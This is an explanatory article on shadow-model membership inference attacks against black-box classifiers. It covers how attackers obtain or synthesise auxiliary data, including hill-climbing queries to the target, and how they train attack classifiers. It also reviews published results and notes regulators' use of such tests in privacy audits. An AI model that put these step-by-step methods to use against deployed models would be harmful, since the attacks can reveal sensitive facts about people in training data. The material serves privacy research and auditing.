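# Shadow models: building training data for inference attacks on black-box models

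## What an attacker wants to learn from a black-box model, and what is missing

A shadow model is a machine-learning model that someone trains as a stand-in for a target model they can query but not inspect. Because they know which records they trained the shadow model on, they can study how its outputs differ between those records and others, then look for the same differences in the target's outputs. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) introduced the technique to determine whether a particular record was in the target's training data. Attackers and auditors still use it mainly for this purpose.

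Most of the research concerns classifiers, models that sort inputs into a fixed set of classes. A developer fits a classifier to a training set, which contains records already labeled with their correct class. To do this, the developer adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) to reduce a loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the labels. For any record, the finished classifier returns a prediction vector, which has one probability per class, adding up to 1. For example, a model that chooses among three treatments might return (0.91, 0.06, 0.03) for a patient. The usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability on the correct class, which is about 0.09 if the first treatment was correct and about 2.8 if the second was.

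An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. A company that rents out a model over the internet gives its customers this kind of access. Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, contrast it with white-box access, where the attacker has the model's parameters, and with a grey zone in between, where the attacker knows, for example, the architecture (the model's type and internal layout) or some of the training settings. Much of the work called "black-box" belongs in that grey zone, as the assumptions below show.

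Learning that someone's record was in a training set can reveal sensitive information about them, even if membership itself looks harmless. For example, a hospital might train a model to set drug doses for one disease, using the records of patients who have it. An outsider who has a patient's record without the diagnosis, and can tell from the model's outputs that the record was in the training set, learns that the patient has the disease. *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), from the French data protection authority CNIL, gives a similar case in which a model predicts lung cancer risk from pollution exposure, and an attacker uses its scores to learn whether people in the training data have the disease. The damage depends on what membership implies, and it implies much less when the training set covers every patient of a large hospital.

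Shokri and colleagues distinguish membership inference, which concerns the extra risk to people whose data the developer used, from inferences that apply equally to everyone else. If a model has learned a real link between a visible trait and a genetic disease, anyone can use that link to guess at the health of a person with the trait, whether or not that person's data went into the model. No developer can prevent this second kind of inference and still have a useful model.

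### The coin-flip game

Researchers define membership inference as a game between a challenger, who trains the model, and an attacker. Ye, Maddi and colleagues (2021), in *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models*, give a version for one fixed record, which runs as follows:

1. The challenger draws a random training set from the population and trains a model on it.
2. The challenger adds the record to that set and trains a second model.
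3. The challenger flips a fair coin to pick one of the two models, and gives the attacker the record and access to that model.
4. The attacker guesses how the coin fell, that is, whether the model's training set contained the record.

An attacker who guesses blindly wins half the time. The amount by which the attacker's win rate exceeds one half, over many rounds, measures how much the model leaks about the record. In *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017) put this excess on a scale from 0 to 1 and called it the membership advantage, which is twice the probability of winning, minus one.

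Yeom and colleagues' own game differs from the one above in that they train only one model, and the coin decides whether the attacker gets a random record from its training set or a fresh one from the population. This gives the average risk over all records. Ye and colleagues fix the record, which gives the risk to one person, averaged over everybody else's data.

### Why members get different outputs

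Training lowers the loss on records in the training set, and on other records only to the extent that they resemble those. When a model does much better on its training set than on fresh records from the same population, it has overfitted, and an attacker can exploit the gap. Yeom and colleagues proved that in some settings the attacker's advantage is proportional to the gap. Shokri and colleagues measured the effect on models they had trained through Google's cloud service. Half of the records they tested were members of the training set, so blind guessing would give an attack precision (the share of flagged records that are members) of 0.5.

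| Data | Classes | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Attack precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 2 | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.503 |
| Shopping records | 2 | 0.999 | 0.984 | 0.505 |
| Shopping records | 20 | 1.000 | 0.781 | 0.590 |
| Location check-ins | 30 | 1.000 | 0.673 | 0.678 |
| Shopping records | 100 | 0.999 | 0.659 | 0.935 |

With no gap, the attack does no better than guessing. But the last two rows have almost the same gap and very different precision, so overfitting alone cannot explain how well the attack works. Shokri and colleagues think the type of model also matters, as does the number of classes, since a longer prediction vector carries more signals. On the 100-class shopping data, one model from Amazon's service overfitted more than Google's but leaked less.

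The other cause is memorization, meaning that a model's output on a record depends on whether that record itself was in the training set, not just on the general pattern. Unusual records are the most exposed. The model can't learn how to classify them from the other records, so its output on them changes noticeably if they are left out of training. *Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models* (2018) reports 16 images, out of 20,000 in a standard set of handwritten digits, whose membership an attacker could infer with over 90% precision in 74% of the models.

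Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting*, examined which records are vulnerable. They trained an image classifier with the usual remedies against overfitting and still measured an attack advantage of about 15%. The most exposed pictures were at the edges of their classes, such as a cat behind a red net and a tiny bird in a wide sky. Their description of the model as not overfitted deserves caution, since it scored 99.9% on its training data and 91.8% on new images. Yeom and colleagues have a cleaner proof that a model can leak without overfitting, but it relies on a training algorithm deliberately designed to leak.

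Better training may not solve the problem, either. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, cite theoretical and experimental work, begun by Vitaly Feldman, suggesting that a model may need to memorize some records to reach the best possible accuracy on new ones.

### The missing examples, and the shadow-model answer

None of this is enough for an attack. Suppose the target assigns a probability of 0.99 to the correct class of a patient's record. The record may have been in the training set, or it may be an easy case that any decent model would get right. To tell the two apart, the attacker needs to know how the target behaves on records that are certainly members and on records that are certainly not. Only the target's owner knows which records are which. Even the simplest attack, proposed by Yeom and colleagues, requires information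 the attacker lacks. It flags a record as a member if its loss is below the average loss on the training set, and the attacker does not know that average.

Of the examples an attacker needs, only known members are hard to get. In a large population, a freshly collected record is almost certainly a non-member, and Ye and colleagues built an attack from such population data without training any shadow models.

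Shadow models supply the missing labelled examples. The attacker trains their own models on their own data, queries each with records from inside and outside its training set, and labels the outputs "in" or "out". The attacker then uses these labelled outputs to build an attack model, which guesses from an output whether the record was in the training set, and applies it to the target model's outputs. The method assumes that similar models, trained in a similar way on similar data, reveal membership in similar ways.

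For the bet to pay off, several things must hold, at least roughly:

- Data: the attacker has auxiliary data distributed like the target's training set. Shokri and colleagues assume that the two do not overlap, which makes the attacker's job harder.
- Architecture: the attacker knows the type and structure of the target, or can rent the service that produced it and let the service choose.
- Training procedure: the attacker can train the shadow models much as the developer trained the target. Renting the same service takes care of this too.
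- Output format: the attacker knows what the inputs and outputs look like and receives the prediction vector. With only the top label to go on, the accuracy of Shokri and colleagues' attack on one shopping model fell from 92% to 66%.

The attacker must also have the full record in question, usually with its correct label, so someone who knows only a patient's name cannot run the attack. This requirement is easy to overlook when judging how realistic a threat is.

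### Measuring an attack

Suppose an attacker tests 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, with these results (the numbers are invented):

| | Flagged as member | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 members | 300 | 700 |
| 1,000 non-members | 50 | 950 |

Precision is the share of flagged records that are members, 300 out of 350, or 86%. It depends on the share of tested records that are members, which here is half. Recall, also called the true-positive rate (TPR), is the share of members that the attack flags, 300 out of 1,000, or 30%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that the attack flags, 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct, 300 plus 950 out of 2,000, or 62.5%. The membership advantage is TPR minus FPR, or 0.25. The earlier definition, twice the accuracy minus one, gives the same value.

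These figures describe one setting of the attack. Most attacks give each record a score and flag those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more members but also wrongly flags more non-members. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR for every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes it in one number, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. The AUC is also the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member.

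For years, most papers reported accuracy or AUC. Carlini and colleagues object that both are averages, and illustrate this with two hypothetical attacks. Attack A is always right about a known 0.1% of users and has a 50% chance of being right about each of the rest. Attack B has a 50.05% chance of being right about each user. Both have an expected accuracy of 50.05%, because attack A gets 0.1% from the known users and 49.95% from guessing about the others.

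Among a million users, half of them members, attack A can identify about 500 members with no false positives by flagging no one outside its special group. That is a serious breach for those 500 people. If attack B flags half of all users, 249,750 of its 500,000 flags are wrong, and the result is useless because nobody can tell which ones.

Real attacks show the same split. Carlini and colleagues ran the simple loss-threshold attack on an image classifier with 92% test accuracy. The attack was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time on the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where its membership predictions should have been most reliable. It was always right about the 1% with the highest loss, which it classified as non-members. So it was useful almost only for identifying non-members, and at an FPR of 0.1% its TPR was zero. Another attack, by Long and colleagues, makes confident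 predictions only about outliers. Its accuracy was just 53.5%, but it identified 2.2% of members at the same FPR.

Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the TPR at a very low FPR, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, along with the full ROC curve on logarithmic axes so that the low end is visible. Salem and colleagues accept that averages can hide the risk to individuals, but they keep the advantage as their main measure because it shows what access to the model adds to prior knowledge and connects to differential privacy, a formal limit on how much any one record can influence the trained model. That is a good reason to use the advantage in proofs, but the TPR at a low FPR is a better guide to whether a released model endangers particular people. Measuring it requires a large test, since an FPR of 0.1% among the 1,000 non-members in the table above is a single person.

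### Auditors use the same procedure

Developers can test what a model leaks by attacking it, and Carlini and colleagues call membership inference by far the most common way to audit a model's privacy. European regulators now ask for such tests. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2025), which brings together the EU's national privacy authorities, lists resistance to membership inference among the things to check when a developer claims that a model is anonymous. This claim matters because the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, does not apply to anonymous models. CNIL includes membership inference among the tests a provider may run, and warns that resistance to one attack does not establish resistance to another.

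CNIL and three French partners are also building a software library for these audits, which they announced in CNIL's *PANAME* (2025). CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt (AMI)* (2026) includes an application form where outside testers state whether they can supply shadow models alongside the target and, if not, whether the obstacle is computing power, code or the software framework.

Writing the code is becoming less of an obstacle. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, Eniolade (2026) gave AI agents a medical prediction model, patient data and a written specification for four security tests. One of the tests was a membership attack with four shadow models. Two of the three agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, completed all 18 of their runs correctly, for a total of $12 and $8 respectively.

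A developer auditing its own model knows the architecture and training settings, and can draw the shadow models' data from the same source as the target's. An outside attacker has to find or create data for the shadow models.

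## Finding or making data for the shadow models

A shadow model is useful only if its training records resemble the target's. Shokri and colleagues describe four ways for an attacker to get such records: collect real ones from the same population, use real ones that contain errors, generate them from statistics about the population, or generate them by querying the target model. The less the attacker starts with, the more work the method takes. An attacker with no data needs to know only the format of the target's inputs, but has to send the target millions of queries.

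### Real records

The best auxiliary data are a fresh sample from the same population as the target's training set. Researchers get one by splitting a dataset they already have. For their shopping experiments, Shokri and colleagues used 197,324 customer records, each showing which of 600 products the customer had bought. They trained the target on 10,000 of these and drew the shadow models' data from the rest.

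An outside attacker has to find data elsewhere, and *Generative clinical time series models trained on moderate amounts of patient data* (2026) lists public records, social media and earlier data breaches as possible sources. *Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (2025), however, calls it a "strong and arguably unrealistic" assumption that an attacker has samples closely resembling the training data. How realistic it is depends on the target, since photographs of cats and trucks are much easier to collect than the records of patients with one particular disease.

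Some developers make it easier to find data for shadow models by publishing how they trained their model and on what. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study of the open language model OLMo 2, treats it as realistic for an attacker to retrain a model from the published recipe, although the exact data mixture may be hard to reproduce.

### Noisy records

An attacker's records may be real but inaccurate, or come from a slightly different group of people. Shokri and colleagues simulated this with location data from Bangkok. Each record had 446 yes-or-no features showing which areas and types of venue a person had visited, and the target model sorted people into 30 types. They replaced some randomly chosen features in the shadow models' data with random values and repeated the attack. Half of the records they tested were members, so the false-positive rate can be calculated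 from the precision and recall they reported.

| Features replaced | Precision | Recall | Implied FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.678 | 0.98 | 47% |
| 10% | 0.666 | 0.99 | 50% |
| 20% | 0.613 | 1.00 | 63% |

Shokri and colleagues conclude that the attack is robust to wrong assumptions about the data. That is fair at 10% noise, but at 20% the attack's precision lost more than a third of its lead over the 0.5 expected from blind guessing. The attack was also weak to begin with, flagging nearly half of the non-members even with clean data. The test is therefore little evidence of how noise would affect an attack that rarely flags non-members.

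### Records made from statistics

An attacker without any individual records may still know the marginal distribution of each feature, which is how common each value is in the population regardless of the other features. The attacker can use these distributions to generate synthetic records without querying the target. For example, if 8% of customers buy cat food, the attacker gives each synthetic customer an 8% chance of having bought it, and does the same for every other product.

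This method loses the connection between features. Real customers who buy cat food often buy cat litter too, but in the synthetic data the two purchases are independent. Shokri and colleagues generated 187,300 shopping records this way.

### Records made by querying the target

With neither records nor statistics, the attacker can use the target itself as a guide. The idea is that inputs the target classifies with high confidence probably resemble its training data. Shokri and colleagues find such inputs by hill climbing, a search that makes random changes and keeps only those that don't make things worse. The attacker picks a class and proceeds as follows:

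1. Fill in a record at random, choosing each feature's value uniformly from all its possible values. Query the target and note the probability it assigns to the chosen class.
2. Propose a new record by changing *k* randomly selected features of the last accepted one. A yes-or-no feature flips, and any other feature gets a new random value.
3. Query the target with the proposal. Accept it if the probability of the chosen class is at least as high as before. Otherwise, discard it and return to the last accepted record.
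4. After a run of consecutive rejections, halve *k*, but never go below a set minimum.
5. Once the chosen class has the highest probability of all the classes, and that probability exceeds a minimum confidence, add the record to the synthetic dataset with a chance equal to the probability. If the record doesn't make it in, continue searching from there.

Halving *k* helps because large changes explore quickly early on, when the record is mostly wrong, but later they would probably make the record worse. The attacker repeats the procedure for each new record and abandons any search that reaches a maximum number of steps.

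For the shopping data, Shokri and colleagues started with *k* at 128 of the 600 features and halved it after every 10 consecutive rejections, down to a minimum of 4. They set the minimum confidence at 0.2, well above the 0.01 that each of the target's 100 classes would get if confidence were split evenly. The finished records had an average confidence of 0.24.

In the attack by Shokri and colleagues, synthetic records serve both as training data for the shadow models and as their non-members. The target model classifies both groups with high confidence, so they argue that the attack model has to find some other difference between the groups and can't just label every confident output a member.

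The greater problem is the number of queries. Each synthetic record took 156 on average, so the 30,000 records that Shokri and colleagues made took about 4.7 million. With any of the other sources, the attacker queries the target only once for each record under test. In *ML-Leaks*, Salem, Zhang and colleagues (2018) object that so many queries are expensive on a paid service and easier for its provider to detect, and they propose training the shadow model on an unrelated dataset instead. They also say that the synthesis is efficient enough only for binary features. The algorithm has a rule for other kinds of features, but Shokri and colleagues tested it on shopping records whose features were all binary.

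### How the sources compare

Shokri and colleagues attacked the same target, a 100-class shopping model trained by Google's service, with three kinds of shadow data. The last two columns of the table below again follow from the precision and recall.

| Shadow data | Shadow models | Precision | Recall | Implied FPR | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real records | 20 | 0.935 | 0.994 | 7% | 96% |
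| Made from marginal distributions | 20 | 0.795 | 0.991 | 26% | 87% |
| Made by querying the target | 8 | 0.896 | 0.526 | 6% | 73% |

With fully synthetic data, the attack missed nearly half of the members, and its accuracy was about 73%. The paper's introduction gives the accuracy as 90%, but that figure matches the attack's precision. The attack was more accurate with records made from simple statistics, but it wrongly flagged far fewer non-members with the fully synthetic data, so an attacker who wants few false positives would prefer the latter.

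The comparison isn't quite fair to the query method, which had fewer shadow models and less data than the marginal method (30,000 records against 187,300). These differences may explain some of the lost recall.

Precision also varied between classes, which the average doesn't show. With records made by querying the target, it was close to the real-data result for most classes, but below 0.1 for a few. Each of these few made up less than 0.6% of the target's training set, and some had fewer than 30 records out of 10,000. The target had seen too few examples to recognize these classes with confidence, so its probabilities gave the search little guidance. With 600 binary features there are about 10^180 possible records, and an unguided search has practically no chance of finding the right ones. But these classes are too small to explain why the attack missed nearly half of all members, so it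 must have missed many in the larger classes too.

Real auxiliary data can have the same kind of gap. For example, an auditor checking whether a developer trained an image model on child sexual abuse material cannot legally collect such material for shadow models. *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* (Thaker, Kale and colleagues, 2025) simulated this problem with harmless images by removing one class at a time from the shadow models' data and testing records from that class. A shadow model trained without a class gives it a probability of about zero, so almost any probability from the target model looks suspiciously high, even for records that were not in the target's training set.

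On a set of images with 20 broad classes, the shadow-model attack found on average 1.4% of the members of the missing class at an FPR of 1%. Flagging records at random would find 1%. A method that trains no shadow models found 3.8%. It learns from the target's outputs on the available classes how high a score to expect for a given non-member.

### What replaces the search for images and text

Shokri and colleagues warn that their search may fail if the inputs are high-resolution images and the classification task is complex. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, usually with 256 possible levels each. A random starting image looks like static. Changing some of its pixels at random produces more static and hardly changes the target's output, so the search has little to guide it. Even if the search reaches a high probability, the result may be static that the target classifies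 as a dog. Shadow models trained on such images would learn little about how the target treats photographs.

A generative model, which produces new images or text resembling its training data, avoids this problem because its outputs look realistic from the start. *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?* (2025) cites earlier work in which people who had only the target model used generated data to train a substitute that performed about as well. If the target is a language model, it can generate the data itself, as in the older method but without hill climbing. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that prompts the target for text and trains a shadow model on the results.

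*Leaky Students* (Lu, Patterson and colleagues, 2026) tested two substitutes for real auxiliary data. The targets were language models that had learned from a larger "teacher" model, and the attacker wanted to know which problems and answers the developer had used in this training. In one test, the language model Qwen3.5-27B wrote new problems and answers based on the records under test, without any information about which ones the target had trained on. Attacks using shadow models trained on this synthetic data were effective in mathematics and medicine but weaker in programming, perhaps because it is hard to match both the requirements of a problem and the structure of its code.

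The other substitute was a public dataset on the same subject. When Lu and colleagues replaced mathematics problems from the target's own source with problems from a public collection, DeepMath-103K, the attack got worse on all five targets. The average AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.78, and the average share of members found at an FPR of 1% fell from 45% to 20%. The AUC fell from 0.916 to 0.772 on one target but only from 0.925 to 0.884 on another. The rates at 1% FPR are rough, because 1% of the 512 non-members in each test is about five records. Even so, the AUC understates how much using the public data weakens the attack.

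Generating data from the records under test is also risky, because a shadow model trained on a near copy of a record no longer shows how a model behaves without that record. Rita, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors*, found a related problem when they used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make variations of a picture. When a variation was too close to a picture in the training set, the target model responded to it as if it were a member too. Variations that differed more gave a better idea of how a model would respond to the picture if it had never trained on it.

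Rita and colleagues query the target with these variations instead of training shadow models on them. They then check whether the target's confidence on the original picture is unusually high compared with its confidence on the variations. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, this method found 83% of members at an FPR of 0.1%. An attack with shadow models found 97%, and an earlier method without them found 23%. When the developer had trained the target with differential privacy, the new method found 2% of members, and an attack with shadow models found 12%.

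These numbers make the method look somewhat better than it is. Rita and colleagues gave every test picture a wrong label, which makes a model memorize it more strongly, and they reported the best result from 36 combinations of generator settings. An outside attacker has no membership labels, so they couldn't tell which combination was best. But the method shows that an attacker who can generate good data may not always need to train any models with it.

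### Does it matter if the data overlap with the target's?

Shokri and colleagues kept the shadow models' data separate from the target's training set and expected any overlap to help the attacker. Other researchers often allow overlap because it is convenient. In most of their experiments, Carlini and colleagues trained the target on a random half of a dataset and the shadow models on other random halves, so about half of each shadow model's records were also in the target's training set. An outsider would rarely have so many of the target's own records, so such experiments may exaggerate the threat.

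Carlini and colleagues checked this on CINIC-10, which combines CIFAR-10 with 210,000 images of the same ten classes from ImageNet, a much larger collection. They trained a target and 128 shadow models on 50,000 images each, and none of the shadow models trained on the record being tested. In one version of the experiment, they drew the shadow models' data from all of CINIC-10. In another, they first removed every image in the target's training set. The attack worked equally well in both. (It found fewer members at low FPRs when the target's images came from CIFAR-10 and the shadow models' from ImageNet.)

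The result makes sense if the shadow models are meant to show how a typical model treats a record it hasn't trained on. The attacker then needs images of the right kind, and it makes little difference whether the target trained on the same ones. The result also means that an experiment with overlapping data can still be a fair guide to what an outsider could do. But CINIC-10 is large enough to supply plenty of other images after the target's are removed. With a small population, such as patients with a rare disease, too few records may remain to train a good shadow model.

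## Training shadow models and an attack classifier

Once the attacker has auxiliary data, the original procedure, from Shokri and colleagues, has six steps:

1. For each shadow model, draw a training set and a held-out set from the auxiliary data. The two sets have the same size and no records in common, but sets for different shadow models may overlap.
2. Train *k* shadow models, each on its own training set, in the same way as the developer trained the target.
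3. Query each shadow model with every record in its training set and label the prediction vectors "in". Then query it with every record in its held-out set and label those "out".
4. Store each result as a row with the record's true class, the prediction vector and the label. Group the rows by true class.
5. For each class, train a binary classifier that takes a prediction vector and returns the probability that the record was a member. Together, these classifiers are the attack model.
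6. Query the target with the record under test, and give the prediction vector to the classifier for that record's true class.

Only the last step involves the target.

Take the model that chooses among three treatments. The rows for patients whose correct treatment is the first one might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| True class | Prediction vector | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | (0.97, 0.02, 0.01) | in |
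| Treatment 1 | (0.94, 0.05, 0.01) | in |
| Treatment 1 | (0.71, 0.22, 0.07) | out |
| Treatment 1 | (0.95, 0.03, 0.02) | out |

The last patient is an easy case, a non-member whose output looks like a member's. The classifier learns from many rows like these how likely each kind of output is to come from a member.

Some accounts of the method, such as the university course notes *CY 7790, Lecture 15* (Kvitca and Shafi, 2021), get the last step slightly wrong by choosing the classifier for the class that the target predicts instead of the true class. This makes a difference whenever the target is wrong. Suppose a patient needs treatment 1 and the target returns (0.05, 0.90, 0.05). Hardly any members in the treatment 1 rows have an output like that, so the classifier for treatment 1 outputs "out". But that output is normal for a member whose correct treatment is treatment 2, so the classifier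 for treatment 2 may well output "in".

### The size of the attack training set

In the shopping experiment, Shokri and colleagues trained 20 shadow models on 10,000 records each and held out another 10,000 for each. Each shadow model produced 20,000 rows, for a total of 400,000. Across 100 classes, that averages 4,000 rows per class, half of them "in" and half "out". A small class with 30 records in every 10,000 would have only about 1,200 rows.

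After setting aside the target's training and test records, Shokri and colleagues had at most 177,324 customer records left for the shadow models. The average record therefore appears more than twice in the 400,000 rows, sometimes as a member and sometimes as a non-member.

Shokri and colleagues used small neural networks with a single hidden layer of 64 units as attack models. They also trained attack models with Google's service, the same black box that trained the target. The number of shadow models ranged from 10 for a set of Texas hospital records to 100 for the CIFAR images.

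### Choices in the design

An attacker who trains shadow models on the same service as the target has few settings to match. Google's Prediction API had none. Amazon's service let customers change the number of passes over the training data and the strength of regularization, a penalty on large parameters that discourages overfitting. Shokri and colleagues uploaded their shadow data to each service as ordinary customers and never learned what kind of model it trained.

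Neither service is open to new customers. Google deprecated its Prediction API in 2018, and Amazon's service no longer accepts new users, according to the AWS documentation page *Learning Algorithm*. An attacker who can't rent the original service has to guess the architecture, which a later section covers.

The attack classifier doesn't need most of the prediction vector. When Shokri and colleagues cut the target's output to its three highest probabilities, the attack's accuracy stayed at 92% on a shopping model and 83% on a hospital model. With only the highest probability and its class, accuracy was still 89% and 82%. In *ML-Leaks*, Salem and colleagues used only the three highest probabilities, sorted from high to low, and found that adding more made little difference on most datasets. In *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation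 based on their CIFAR-10 tests, where the scores after the third were usually close to zero. The members they detected with the top three scores were largely those they detected with all ten.

Sorting the probabilities has a practical advantage, because the attacker no longer needs to know the record's true class. The price is that a confident wrong answer looks the same as a confident right one. Song and Mittal (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, show how much this can matter, using the entropy of the prediction vector:

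H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of class i. The entropy is zero when one class has all the probability, whether or not it is the correct one. Song and Mittal's modified version takes the true class y into account:

M = −(1 − p_y) log p_y − Σ_{i≠y} pᵢ log(1 − pᵢ)

Modified entropy is zero when the target model assigns probability 1 to the correct class, and it grows without limit as the probability assigned to a wrong class approaches 1. On a hospital model, an attack using modified entropy was right 67.7% of the time, compared with 60.2% for one using ordinary entropy.

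Shokri and colleagues trained a separate attack classifier for each class because a model's outputs follow different patterns in different classes. Other researchers train one classifier for all classes and give it the class as an extra input. Kvitca and Shafi point out that there is no evidence that a single, sufficiently large attack model would do worse. A single model would also avoid the problem of small classes, since it learns from all the rows together.

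The attack model does not have to be a neural network either. Song and Mittal train one shadow model and use it to find, for each class, the probability threshold that best separates members from non-members. They flag a record as a member if the target gives its true class at least that probability. The table compares the accuracy of this attack with that of neural attack models from earlier papers, all on targets without special defenses.

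| Target | Neural attack model | Threshold per class |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping, 100 classes | 67.6% | 67.1% |
| Hospital stays, 100 classes | 63.0% | 67.8% |
| CIFAR-100 images | 67.7% | 73.7% |
| Location check-ins, 30 classes | 81.1% | 76.3% |

The threshold attack did clearly better than the neural network on two targets and clearly worse on one. A neural network has settings such as the number of layers and the learning rate, and a poor choice can make the target look safer than it is. A threshold has no such settings to tune, so it is a sensible place for an auditor to start. It is worth setting a separate threshold for each class, since a single threshold for all classes got 64.7% on the hospital model, about three percentage points less.

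### What the original attack achieved

On the 100-class shopping data, the attack's median precision across classes was 0.94 against Google's model and 0.74 against Amazon's in its default setting, with recall close to 1 for both. The paper's introduction also calls these figures "accuracy". If recall is 1 and half the tested records are members, a precision of 0.74 implies an accuracy of about 82% and a false-positive rate of about 35%.

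Results on other data varied widely. The following table covers the models trained by Google. Its last column gives the calculated precision of a much simpler attack, which labels as a member every record the target classifies correctly. This attack's TPR is the target's training accuracy and its FPR is the target's test accuracy, so with equal numbers of members and non-members, its precision is the training accuracy divided by the sum of the training and test accuracies.

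| Data | Classes | Gap between training and test accuracy | Precision, shadow-model attack | Precision, flagging correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income (Adult) | 2 | 0.006 | 0.503 | 0.502 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 10 | 0.056 | 0.517 | 0.515 |
| Shopping | 2 | 0.015 | 0.505 | 0.504 |
| Shopping | 10 | 0.133 | 0.550 | 0.536 |
| Shopping | 20 | 0.219 | 0.590 | 0.561 |
| Location check-ins | 30 | 0.327 | 0.678 | 0.598 |
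| Shopping | 50 | 0.307 | 0.860 | 0.591 |
| Shopping | 100 | 0.340 | 0.935 | 0.603 |
| Hospital stays | 100 | 0.151 | 0.657 | 0.564 |

In the first five rows, shadow models improved precision by less than 0.03. The attack there relied mostly on the fact that a model makes fewer mistakes on its training data. On the shopping data with 50 and 100 classes, shadow models improved precision by about 0.3, so the probabilities must have carried a lot of information about membership beyond whether the answer was right.

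The number of classes may affect the attack's success, as overfitting does. Shokri and colleagues argue that a model with more classes has to retain more about its training records to tell the classes apart. That is plausible, but their shopping experiment can't isolate the effect. The training set always had 10,000 records, so going from 2 classes to 100 also cut the average class from 5,000 records to 100, and the gap between training and test accuracy grew as well.

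Shokri and colleagues suggest that the attack failed on the census data partly because of the tiny gap and partly because the data has only two classes. Each probability is then 1 minus the other, so the attack has only one number to work with. For the digits, they blame the small number of classes and the lack of variety within each class.

Overfitting still matters a great deal. In another of their experiments, moderate regularization raised a shopping model's test accuracy from 66% to 72% and cut the attack's accuracy from 92% to 77%.

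### Why Google's model leaked more than Amazon's

The full figures for the two services on the 100-class shopping data are as follows:

| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap | Median attack precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.999 | 0.656 | 0.343 | 0.94 |
| Amazon, default (10 passes) | 0.941 | 0.468 | 0.473 | 0.74 |
| Amazon, 100 passes, more regularization | 1.000 | 0.504 | 0.496 | 0.84 |

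An attacker who labeled every correctly classified record a member would get a precision of about 0.60 against Google's model and 0.67 against both of Amazon's, even though Google's model leaks more. The extra leakage must therefore come from the model's probabilities, which the accuracy gap doesn't take into account. A model may classify a member correctly whether it gives the right class a probability of 0.4 or 0.99, but 0.99 gives the attacker a much clearer signal.

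Shokri and colleagues believe the type of model is responsible for the leak. AWS documents that Amazon's service used multinomial logistic regression for problems with more than two classes. This kind of model gives each product a separate weight for each class and adds up the weights of everything a customer bought. A product counts the same whatever else is in the basket, which limits how closely the model can fit one customer's combination of purchases. If Google's service used a more flexible model, that could explain the leak, but Google never disclosed what it used.

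The two Amazon models are easier to compare with each other because they came from the same service. The one trained with 100 passes was more overfitted and leaked more, which supports Shokri and colleagues' conclusion that more overfitting means more leakage only when comparing models of the same type.

### Small, overfitted targets

The target models in these experiments were much less accurate than any model people would deploy today. Shokri and colleagues' largest CIFAR-100 model classified only 20% of new images correctly, and their CIFAR-10 model 60%. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) gives the best accuracy as about 96% on CIFAR-100 and 99.5% on CIFAR-10. The attack's median precision against Shokri and colleagues' CIFAR-100 model was 0.97.

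More training data weakened the attack slightly. On CIFAR-10, median precision fell from 0.78 to 0.71 as Shokri and colleagues increased the training set from 2,500 images to 15,000. These experiments showed that ordinary-looking prediction services could reveal whether a record was in their training data, but the precision figures are a poor guide to how well the same attack would work on a large, well-trained model.

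Later research often had the same problem. Jebreel and colleagues reviewed 13 influential attacks, covering 61 combinations of attack and dataset. Only 37 combinations had enough information to calculate the target's accuracy gap, and the gap was over 10 percentage points in 27 of them.

### One shadow model instead of ten

Shokri and colleagues expected more shadow models to make the attack more accurate. Salem and colleagues tested whether the attacker needs more than one. They split each dataset into four equal parts, giving the target model and a single shadow model one part each for members and one for non-members. They trained one attack classifier for all classes, on the three highest probabilities.

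On CIFAR-100, this attack had a precision and recall of 0.95. The original method, with ten shadow models and 100 attack classifiers, had a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.94. Salem and colleagues also tried their own attack with one to ten shadow models on four datasets and found no significant difference.

The simpler design probably needs fewer shadow models because it trains one classifier on all the rows instead of dividing them among many. In the original shopping experiment, one shadow model would have produced 20,000 rows, or about 200 for each of the 100 classifiers. The single classifier also has a simpler pattern to learn because it takes only three inputs.

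The CIFAR-100 comparison was also an easy test. The target classified about 22% of new images correctly and nearly all of its training images. Labeling every correctly classified image a member would have given a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 1. That is an accuracy of 89%, compared with 95% for the shadow-model attacks. When members are that easy to recognize, one shadow model and ten are both likely to do well. The result shows that an attacker needs very little computing power to exploit a badly overfitted model. It doesn't apply to attacks that examine one record at a time, which usually need many more shadow models.

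### No shadow models at all

Salem and colleagues' simplest attack uses no shadow model. It queries the target with a record and flags the record as a member if the highest probability in the output is above a threshold. The attack requires no training, no auxiliary data and no knowledge of the record's true class.

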